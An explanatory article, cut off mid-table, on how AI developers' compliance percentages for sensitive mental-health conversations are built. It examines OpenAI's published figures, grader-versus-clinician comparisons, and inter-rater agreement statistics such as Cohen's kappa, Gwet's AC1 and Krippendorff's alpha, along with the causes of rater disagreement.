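# Compliance percentages in AI safety reports and the reliability of the labels behind them

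## How a compliance percentage is made

A compliance percentage is the share of an AI model's tested responses that meet a stated standard of behaviour. The standard may forbid content such as instructions for making a weapon, or require an action such as directing a person in crisis to a helpline. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish these percentages in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) and in announcements of safety work. When they claim progress, they usually compare a new model's percentage with its predecessor's.

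Each compliance percentage summarizes hundreds or thousands of judgments about individual responses. There is no answer key for judging a reply to someone who may be losing touch with reality, and two experienced psychiatrists can disagree about whether the same reply was good enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's compliance in difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92%, and that the experts who rated responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

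### From policy to percentage

The process starts with a policy for how the model should behave. Under OpenAI's policy document, the Model Spec, the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, and should pay attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. These instructions are too general to score a response against, so the developer writes a rubric, the criteria that a person or a program uses to judge a response. OpenAI's detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the properties of sensitive conversations and what ideal and undesired responses look like.

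In an invented exchange, a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the radio, that last night's message was about the user's tablets, and that the tablets are now in the bin. The model replies that this sounds frightening, that it cannot know what is behind the messages, and that it might be worth talking to the doctor about the tablets at some point. The rubric has three criteria: the response must not affirm the belief, must not encourage the user to stop prescribed treatment, and must direct the user to real-world help with suitable urgency.

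A rater is a person who labels responses as compliant or non-compliant. Suppose three clinicians rate the reply. The first finds all three criteria met and labels it compliant. The second labels it non-compliant, thinking "at some point" far too relaxed for someone who has just thrown away medication, and the third agrees with the second. The majority label, non-compliant, can then serve as the reference label, which is treated as correct when someone checks a grader. A grader is a language model or classifier that automatically labels responses, using the conversation, reply and rubric supplied by the developer. If the grader labels this reply compliant, that counts as an error, even though one of the three clinicians gave the same label.

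To calculate a compliance percentage, a developer needs a set of test conversations. Some developers draw on real use. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from difficult examples in production data, which comes from users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the typical item as a very long conversation whose earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models, which the tested model must then continue. Other test sets use invented conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test set developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language news report, says the set contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are non-acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. For each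 conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria worth between minus 10 and 10 points, and a third reviewed them. Each conversation therefore has its own rubric, whereas a policy test applies the same rules to a whole category.

Next the developer runs the model on the set and collects its responses. A language model can answer the same message differently on each run, and for MentalHealthBench OpenAI generated four responses per model. The scores can also depend on whether the developer includes the product's additional safeguards in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores for the model without them, so ChatGPT users may get a safer system than the one tested.

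Then someone has to label the responses. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in high-risk mental-health conversations, describes in some detail how clinicians do this. Before the formal phase, every rater reviewed the rubric, discussed how to interpret it and independently rated five training transcripts. Six clinicians then completed the rating. Their software showed each transcript beside the rubric, rejected incomplete forms, locked forms after submission and never assigned a clinician the same transcript twice.

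Clinicians' time is expensive, so a developer that tests every new model on thousands of conversations will mostly use a grader. Whether the grader's labels can be trusted then has to be checked separately. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of an open-source safety test named VERA-MH, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, for a total of 1,350 ratings. The researchers then compared the labels of a grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the clinicians' consensus, which served as the reference label.

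What remains is a division: compliant labels over all labels. Even here the evaluator has choices to make, and they move the result.

Some rubric items never come up in a conversation. *K-Bench* accepts "not applicable" as an answer but leaves those items out of the denominator, so they do not lower the score. If a model meets six of ten items, fails two, and the other two never come up, it scores 75% under this rule, compared with 60% if the items that never came up counted as failures.

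The unit of counting matters more. OpenAI's standard tests label only the model's final response. For the simulated mental-health conversations in its GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI labels every message from the model and reports the share that breaks no policy. If a conversation has twenty model messages and only the tenth is harmful, it scores 100% when only the last message counts, 95% when all messages count equally, and zero when one violation fails the whole conversation. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed policy in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each conversation hypothetically had twenty model messages, 99% could still mean a violation in as many as one conversation in five.

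An average also depends on the mix of items in the test set. *HealthBench*, an earlier OpenAI test of health conversations, has 5,000 items. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 of them as concerning mental health. Of those, about 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis and 3 (0.9%) psychosis. If each conversation were graded pass or fail, a model could fail all 15 on suicidal crisis and still score 95% on the mental health conversations.

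### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, and on 27 October it published results for the update in three areas: mental health (signs of psychosis, mania and delusions), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance (signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations). OpenAI measured each area in three ways. A grader labelled responses to more than 1,000 difficult conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists rated a smaller number of responses, and the company estimated the change in production traffic.

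| | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: compliant, GPT-5 of August 2025 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Grader: compliant, GPT-5 of October 2025 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in non-compliance, calculated from the two rows above | about 89% | about 61% | about 94% |
| Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
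| Estimated fall in non-compliance in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Agreement between clinicians | 71–77% across the areas | 71–77% across the areas | 71–77% across the areas |

The third row, which is not from OpenAI, converts the grader's scores into relative falls in failures, the form OpenAI used for its other results. For mental health, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. That is a fall of 65 points out of 73, or about 89%. Failures fell from 23% to 9% for self-harm, or about 61%, and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance, or 94%. The choice of form can change which result looks best. Mental health improved most in percentage points (65, against 47 for emotional reliance), but emotional reliance had the larger relative fall in failures.

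Readers cannot work out the underlying rates from a relative fall. The clinicians' 39% would fit a drop from 80% undesired responses to 49%, or from 10% to 6%, and OpenAI published neither the earlier rate nor the later one. Its headline claim that the new model falls short "65-80%" less often matches the production estimates and also omits the rates. An 80% reduction leaves a fifth of the earlier failures, so if 5% of responses failed before, 1% fail afterwards. Misinterpreting this claim, heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the release, reported that more than 20% of responses still fell short. It also presented the rise from 27% to 92% as a change in how ChatGPT handled its users' conversations, but those scores come from a test set that OpenAI had deliberately filled with hard cases.

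OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but does not give the starting rate. If this means a relative rise in safe responses, the rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which would remove one eighth.

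### Why the clinicians' figures do not check the grader's

The table's 89% and 39% falls come from different comparisons, so they don't show that the grader found a larger improvement than the clinicians did. The grader's figure compares the October version of GPT-5 with the version of 15 August. The clinicians' figure compares the October version with GPT-4o, the older model that GPT-5 had replaced as the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the two sets of results in neighbouring sentences, as most summaries would. heise online remarked that the reason for the change of comparison model was unclear, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give one.

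Bringing in a third figure widens the mismatch between the clinicians' 39% and the grader's 89%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, as first launched, gave more than 25% fewer non-ideal responses to mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's undesired responses are set at 100, the launch version of GPT-5 is below 75, and the clinicians' 39% reduction puts the October version at 61. The drop from the launch version to the October version is therefore under 19%, compared with the grader's 89%.

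We can't take that result at face value, because the 25% came from a different measurement, and the launch version may not have ranked the same way against GPT-4o on the conversations that the clinicians or the grader labelled. But it does show that, although the two results can't be compared because their baselines differ, we can't assume they would agree if the baselines were the same.

The three clinician samples add up to 1,814, in line with OpenAI's "more than 1,800 model responses", so n appears to count responses. These came from more than one model, but OpenAI does not say how many came from each. A direct check of the grader would require the clinicians and the grader to label the same responses, and OpenAI does not report that they did.

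The production estimates, by contrast, cover users' real conversations, where the relevant cases are so rare that they are difficult to measure. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so part of it may be due to the safeguards rather than the model that the grader tested.

### Other percentages for the same two models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day as the announcement, compares the same two versions of GPT-5. Language models graded the responses, and the metric, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. The two versions scored 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health, and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. The announcement reports these scores as percentages with the decimals cut off, so 0.976 becomes 97%.

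The announcement calls the model "92% compliant with our desired behaviors", but the addendum's definition requires only the absence of disallowed output, which is a lower standard as written. The reply about the tablets in the bin might well meet that standard and still fall short of what a clinician would want. If the two documents report the same measurement, as seems likely from the matching digits, the 92% probably reflects the lower standard.

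The self-harm scores in the addendum and the announcement do not match. Instead of a single self-harm score for text conversations, the addendum gives one for self-harm intent, which rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and one for self-harm instructions, which rose from 0.805 to 0.890. Pooling them could not produce the announcement's 77% for the August model, which scored above 80% on both, so the test sets must differ. The addendum lists only the mental-health and emotional-reliance sets as new, whereas the announcement attributes its self-harm scores to "new automated evaluations". The announcement's metric is also compliance with desired behaviour rather than the absence of disallowed content. Sixteen days later, OpenAI scored both versions again for comparison with GPT-5.1, and several scores changed.

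| Self-harm test | GPT-5 of August | GPT-5 of October | Change in non-compliance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October announcement | 77% | 91% | down 61% |
| OpenAI, October addendum: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | down 47% |
| OpenAI, October addendum: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | down 44% |
| OpenAI, October addendum: image input | 99.4% | 99.4% | none |
| OpenAI, November card: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | none |
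| OpenAI, November card: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | down 60% |
| OpenAI, November card: image input | 98.3% | 97.5% | up 47% |

Every row concerns the August and October versions of one model and some form of self-harm. The first row alone suggests that the update removed most of the failures. The November row for intent shows no change, and the last row shows a slight decline, which looks large in the right-hand column only because so few responses failed to begin with. OpenAI gives no reason for the differences between October and November, though it had noted that its new tests might evolve. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renames the metric "safe completion rate" and extends it to the model's actions. It cautions more explicitly that policies, graders and datasets change over time and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable.

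Neither October document gives readers enough information to estimate properly how much of the movement between rows is due to chance. Neither gives an uncertainty interval (a range that allows for the limited size of the sample) for any compliance score, and the addendum omits the number of conversations in each set. The announcement describes agreement between clinicians as "fair" but gives only the raw 71–77%, without a chance-corrected figure, which would allow for the matches two raters would produce by luck. A modest study can provide both kinds of information. The VERA-MH validation, using 90 conversations, reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among its clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

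It is unclear what a single October figure such as 92% means, because qualified people who rate such responses reach the same verdict only about three times in four. The rise from 27% to 92% is also hard to interpret, since both figures depend on the conversations, rubric and grader that the developer chose.

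## What agreement between raters measures

The 71-77% that OpenAI reported for its clinicians is percent agreement, the share of responses that two raters label the same way. OpenAI's clinicians labeled each response "desirable" or "undesirable".

With three or more raters, researchers usually count the pairs of raters who agree. Three clinicians form three pairs, and when they split two to one, as they did over the reply about the tablets in the bin, only one of those pairs agrees. If three clinicians rate every response and 74% of pairs agree, the clinicians are unanimous on 61% of responses and split on the other 39%. OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians rated each response or whether it counted pairs, so we can't tell how many responses were in dispute.

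### Correcting for chance

Raters can agree often by chance alone. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio's survey of how researchers check people who label text, gives two reasons why percent agreement can't be compared across studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of labels. Two raters who pick labels at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, one label may be much more common than the rest. If two raters, without reading the items, each give the common label to a random 95% of them and a second label to the rest, they will agree on about 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²).

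Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Let *a* be the percent agreement, written as a fraction, and let *p*A and *p*B be the shares of responses that raters A and B call desirable. If the raters kept those shares but labelled independently of each other, they would be expected to agree at the rate

*e* = *p*A × *p*B + (1 − *p*A) × (1 − *p*B)

and kappa is

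κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa is the agreement found beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It counts the pairs of raters who agree and calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. The difference is usually small. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with 70% agreement, pooling the labels gives 0.341 and Cohen's method gives 0.348.

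Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Researchers can use it when some ratings are missing, and they can weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that "safe" against "harmful" counts for more than "safe" against "borderline". Researchers choose the weights, and different weights give different alphas for the same ratings. With two unordered labels and no missing ratings, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa.

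The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical scores, such as the points a response earns on MentalHealthBench. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. Some versions ignore a constant gap between a strict rater and a lenient one, while others count it as disagreement, so a report has to name the version it used.

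Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative to kappa, has the same form but a different chance term:

AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

and *p* is the average of the two raters' shares. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain where *g* comes from. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some items only, by tossing a fair coin, and takes an even split between the labels as a sign of guessing. The more one label dominates, the less guessing AC1 assumes and the less it subtracts. Kappa does the reverse, since a dominant label makes chance matches more likely.

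Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal when the labels are fairly balanced. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's own handbook, gives an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects and use the two categories about equally often. Kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

### What 74% agreement can mean

Suppose two clinicians rate 100 responses and agree on 74. The table covers the cases where each of them calls 50, 70, 80 or 85 of the responses desirable.

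| Each rater calls desirable | Both say desirable | Both say undesirable | They disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 70 | 57 | 17 | 26 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 67 | 7 | 26 | 68% | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 85 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 74.5% | −0.02 | 0.65 |

If two raters agree on 74% of items and each labels 80% of the items desirable, the chance agreement used in kappa is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.19. The chance agreement used in AC1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so AC1 is (0.74 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.62.

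The column for "both say undesirable" shows why kappa falls. In the top row, each clinician finds 50 undesirable responses, and the other confirms 37 of them, or 74%. At 80% desirable, each finds 20 and the other confirms only seven. At 85%, each finds 15 and the other confirms two. Percent agreement is 74% in every row, but the rows would lead to very different conclusions about whether clinicians can recognize a bad response.

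Interpreting OpenAI's 71-77% agreement therefore requires the label frequencies, which OpenAI did not publish. The range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician called half of the responses desirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if each called 80% desirable.

The figures rule out the most lopsided splits between labels. In every disagreement, one of the two clinicians chose "undesirable". They disagreed on 23% to 29% of responses, so they must have used that label at least 11.5% to 14.5% of the time on average.

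### The kappa paradox

Two people who agree on three responses in four can still have a kappa of only 0.19. When one label dominates, agreement can be high and kappa low, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which five language models sorted 6,675 prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. On one set of 320 malicious-code prompts, pairs of models agreed 98.9% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.006 because almost every label was "code". On three sets with a more even mix of labels, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

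Critics of kappa object to its chance term, *e*. AgreeStat argues that *e* is a probability of agreement only if the two raters' labels are independent, and raters who agree most of the time are clearly responding to the same features of the items. Some of their agreements may be due to chance, but surely fewer than the formula assumes.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give a practical argument for AC1. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials, including whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues considered the kappa value misleading and suggested that AC1 might always be appropriate.

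Artstein and Poesio, by contrast, argue that low kappas on lopsided data are justified. Raters are reliable if they can tell the categories apart, and a rater who labelled everything "desirable" without reading it would still agree with a careful colleague most of the time. Agreement on the rare label is what shows skill. When one rater uses each label as often as the other does, kappa equals the difference between two proportions. In the 80% row, the second clinician labels as undesirable seven of the 20 responses the first clinician called undesirable (35%) and 13 of the 80 the first called desirable (16%). Kappa is the difference, 0.19.

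Vach and Gerke add that AC1 can be high even when raters show no skill. If two raters each call 90% of items positive, they must agree on at least 80% of the items, because their negative labels can produce disagreement on at most 20%. At 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The raters who blindly give one label to 95% of items, and so agree on 90.5%, would get an AC1 of about 0.90.

The clinical-trial data fit this defence of kappa better than they fit Zec and colleagues' conclusion. The three evaluators classified four, zero and six trials as community-randomized. With so few such labels, average pairwise agreement can't be below 88%, so the 84% must be the share of trials on which all three agreed (48 of 57). The ten community labels therefore fell on nine different trials, and two evaluators picked the same trial only once. Agreement was high because most trials were not community-randomized,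 and kappa was low because the evaluators rarely agreed on which trials were.

Kappa is less informative when the sample may not contain any of the rare category. On a set of 160 prompts for coding agents, Young and Moody's five models were unanimous on 100 and split four to one on the other 60, and the majority always chose "code". Kappa was −0.08. Perhaps all 160 prompts did request code and the dissenting models made mistakes, or perhaps some were borderline and the models couldn't agree on which. We can't tell from the labels alone. Young and Moody sensibly report raw agreement next to kappa and flag kappa as uninformative for such sets.

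Kappa is more useful than AC1 for compliance percentages because the rare label is usually the failure, and safety tests are supposed to find failures. In the 80% row, AC1 is 0.62 even though each clinician confirmed only about a third of the other's undesirable verdicts. The counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient, since readers can calculate both from them.

### Where "fair" and 0.80 come from

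The best-known verbal scale is from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called kappa values of zero or below "poor", those above zero and up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary and offered them as a guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

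The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from content analysis, a field in which researchers code texts to draw conclusions about them. In 1980 Klaus Krippendorff suggested that values above 0.80 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.80 allowed tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio describe how a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta brought these cut-offs into research on language technology, where many people then treated them as targets. Krippendorff had proposed the lower cut-off very cautiously, and by 2004 he considered even 0.80 a low standard. Medical researchers often accept values above 0.40.

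None of these numbers is based on how much harm a given level of disagreement would do. The same result can pass in one field and fail in another. A kappa of 0.48, the highest in the table, is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The clinicians in the VERA-MH validation had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's 0.80.

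Switching coefficients can also change the word used to describe the same ratings. For one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which it calls "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to labeling AC1 values this way, because Landis and Koch designed their bands for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

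OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair" without naming a scale, so it could equally have meant the word in its everyday sense or as a category on Landis and Koch's scale. On that scale, "fair" reliability with 74% agreement would imply that each clinician gave the more common of the two labels to roughly 68% to 79% of responses.

### From agreement to rater error

Agreement also tells us something about how often raters are wrong, provided that each response has a true label, which is open to doubt when experts disagree on principle. Suppose that both raters are equally accurate, that they are as likely to fail a good response as to pass a bad one, and that their errors are independent. Let *s* be the chance that a rater gives the true label. With only two labels, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

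*a* = *s*² + (1 − *s*)².

Solving for *s*, and leaving out the solution in which raters are wrong more often than right, gives

*s* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

For 71% agreement, *s* is 0.82, and for 77% it is 0.87, so each clinician would mislabel about 13% to 18% of responses. OpenAI's grader found 3% to 9% of the October model's responses non-compliant, depending on the area. If one of these clinicians had labelled the same responses with the same error rate, they would have made more mistakes than the number of failures the grader reported.

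This means that differences of a few percentage points are smaller than the error we should expect from a single expert. We still don't know how often the grader was wrong, and the clinicians' set of responses may have been harder to judge.

That conclusion depends little on the assumptions. When two raters disagree about a response that has a true label, exactly one of them is wrong. Agreement of 71% to 77% means they disagree on 23% to 29% of responses, so their average error rate must be at least half of that, or 11.5% to 14.5%. This minimum is above 9% and holds however their errors are distributed.

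Assuming that raters are equally accurate affects the estimated error rate for each rater far more than the average. If two equally accurate raters agreed on 74% of responses, each would be wrong on about 15%. If one were never wrong, the other would be wrong on 26%, for an average of 13%. A single agreement figure can't distinguish these cases. Artstein, in a later chapter on agreement studies, warns that overall coefficients can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items. Young and Moody's five models had a respectable overall kappa of 0.77, but one labelled 61% of the prompts "code" and another 74%.

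The assumption that errors are symmetric is also doubtful, since clinicians may be more likely to pass a response that misses a subtle warning sign than to fail a good one. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are truly desirable and 20 are not, and each clinician independently misses half of the bad ones. To agree on 74 responses, each would also have to reject about nine good ones. Each would then make about 19 errors, including ten bad responses labeled desirable, compared with 15 errors under symmetry. Each would also call 81% of the responses desirable, compared with 71% under symmetry, so the label frequencies would give some indication of whether errors were symmetric.

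Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because raters tend to struggle with the same responses. Suppose that 48 of 100 responses are clear enough that every rater labels them correctly, and the other 52 are so hard that each rater might as well toss a coin. The raters would agree on all 48 clear responses and, on average, half of the hard ones, which again makes 74. But each rater would mislabel an average of 26 responses rather than 15.

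Shared misconceptions are worse, since they raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose two clinicians learned in the same training session that any mention of a doctor counts as directing the user to help. Both would pass the reply about the tablets in the bin, and if that verdict is wrong, their mistake would count as agreement. If they shared such mistakes on 10% of responses and erred independently on the rest, 74% agreement would mean each was wrong on about 26% of responses.

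Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If three raters each erred independently on 13% to 18% of responses, the majority would be wrong on only about 5% to 8%, but a vote can't correct a mistake that all three make. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two raters partly to make a shared misreading of the instructions less likely. They also caution that experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know what the study is looking for, even if other people following the written instructions would choose different labels. High agreement within such a group is weak evidence that its labels are correct, and in principle two raters could agree on every response and be wrong about all of them.

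## Mistakes, unclear rules and principled disagreement

Raters' error rate is meaningful only if each response has a true label. Whether a response has one depends on why the raters disagreed about it.

One clinician passed the reply about the tablets in the bin, and two failed it. The clinician who passed it may have overlooked the user's remark about the bin, a slip that they would correct on a second reading. Adding raters helps with slips because people seldom overlook the same sentence, so the raters who noticed it can outvote the one who missed it.

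Or perhaps all three clinicians read the reply carefully, but the rubric requires "suitable urgency" without defining it. One accepted "at some point", while the others expected "today". Adding more raters would only show how many people read the phrase each way. A clearer rubric would resolve the disagreement over this reply and others like it, for example by requiring the model to recommend calling the prescriber the same day whenever a user has stopped taking medication.

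The clinicians may also disagree about what a good response is. One may believe that pressing a frightened, suspicious person will end the conversation, so a gentle mention of the doctor offers the best chance of treatment. Another may believe that a chatbot must always give urgent advice plainly because it can't ring the next morning to check. Both standards are defensible, and neither clinician has misread anything. If the developer writes one standard into the rubric, raters may apply it consistently, but their agreement would result from the developer's choice.

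A label is disputed when qualified raters carefully apply the same rubric and still disagree. These disputes come from unclear rules or conflicting standards rather than careless mistakes.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, draw the same distinctions. They recommend training and quality control for mistakes, rewriting for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where raters hold different values. Their example of an ambiguous policy is a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. They concede that ambiguity and differing values overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often requires choosing between values. They object to majority voting as the standard way to resolve disagreements, because a two-to-one split looks the same whatever caused it.

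### Finding out why raters differ

Researchers can remove some ambiguity before the main labelling starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes how its annotation team labelled about 50 pilot samples, revised the guidelines wherever questions came up, and only then had five annotators label each sample. All five chose different labels on about 1% of samples, which the paper treats as evidence that the remaining disagreements did not come from unclear guidelines. This evidence is weak, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and annotators split between two readings of a sentence would never produce five different labels.

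Asking annotators to explain their labels is slow, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a simple model for each annotator that predicts their labels from concepts in the text, such as a mention of weapons. In tests with language models as annotators, these predictions were right more than 80% of the time. Comparing two annotators' models shows which concepts they weigh differently, but someone still has to find out whether the difference comes from a misreading or a conviction.

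With enough labels, researchers can also estimate where the disagreement comes from. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a response met one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

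For some of these cases, other physicians had separately recorded what was uncertain. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. A developer could therefore prevent some splits by adding the missing details to its test conversations. But these two problems explained only about 3% of the variance, so the cause of most splits remains unknown, and slips could account for many.

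### Rules that leave the case open

OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer than a rubric, but it also doesn't settle every case. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and collected replies from five OpenAI models. They gave each reply and the full Model Spec to three graders: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each grader labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two as flagged.

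Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The compliance percentage would therefore be 52% with Claude as the grader, 64% with Gemini and 65% with o3. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, similar to the agreement rate among OpenAI's clinicians, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec. In one case, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provides one. o3 passed the reply because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude flagged it because leaving out established theories conflicts with the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy.

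In another case, a model explains bank lending with a made-up scoring formula. Claude passed this as educational, while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. OpenAI could settle that case by adding a sentence on when disclaimers are needed.

A third case is harder to settle by rewording the rules. A user asks the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini passed the refusal, citing a principle that lets the model push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. Claude flagged it, citing the user's right to transform their own material. OpenAI would have to decide which of these two principles matters more before it could write a clearer rule.

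The requests were deliberately difficult, so the graders would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. Their written reasons may also not reflect how they reached their verdicts, a problem Oesterling and colleagues raise about both people and models.

When graders disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts can matter more than the choice of grader. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's models diverged most and counted those where all five models' replies failed. The share was 9.7% when a reply failed only if most graders flagged it, and 49.4% when a single flag was enough.

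*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model produce harmful output. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the grader to decide what counted as harmful.

The researchers then ran eight automatic evaluators from this literature on identical outputs. Depending on the evaluator, between 1.9% and 7.7% of the 520 responses from Llama-3, a small open model, were labelled harmful. The same responses would therefore give a compliance percentage between 92.3% and 98.1%, and the highest count of failures was about four times the lowest.

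The evaluators' results differed partly because they used different criteria. One evaluator counted any response without a refusal, while others looked for unsafe text. When the model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Other differences were plain errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

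The percentage of responses counted as harmful also depended on the cutoff. One grader scored harm from 1 to 5, and 4.6% of responses scored 3 or higher, while 1.3% scored 5.

Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. One rated Llama-2 harmful more often than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated Llama-2 harmful less often (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One member of the research team assigned those labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit standard rather than as the truth.

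### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Conflicting standards are harder to demonstrate than unclear rules, because researchers first have to rule out a misunderstanding of the task. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* by combining ratings with interviews.

The study used 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, which gave 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, practising on other examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated every response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The ICC column below gives the intraclass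 correlation for a single rater.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
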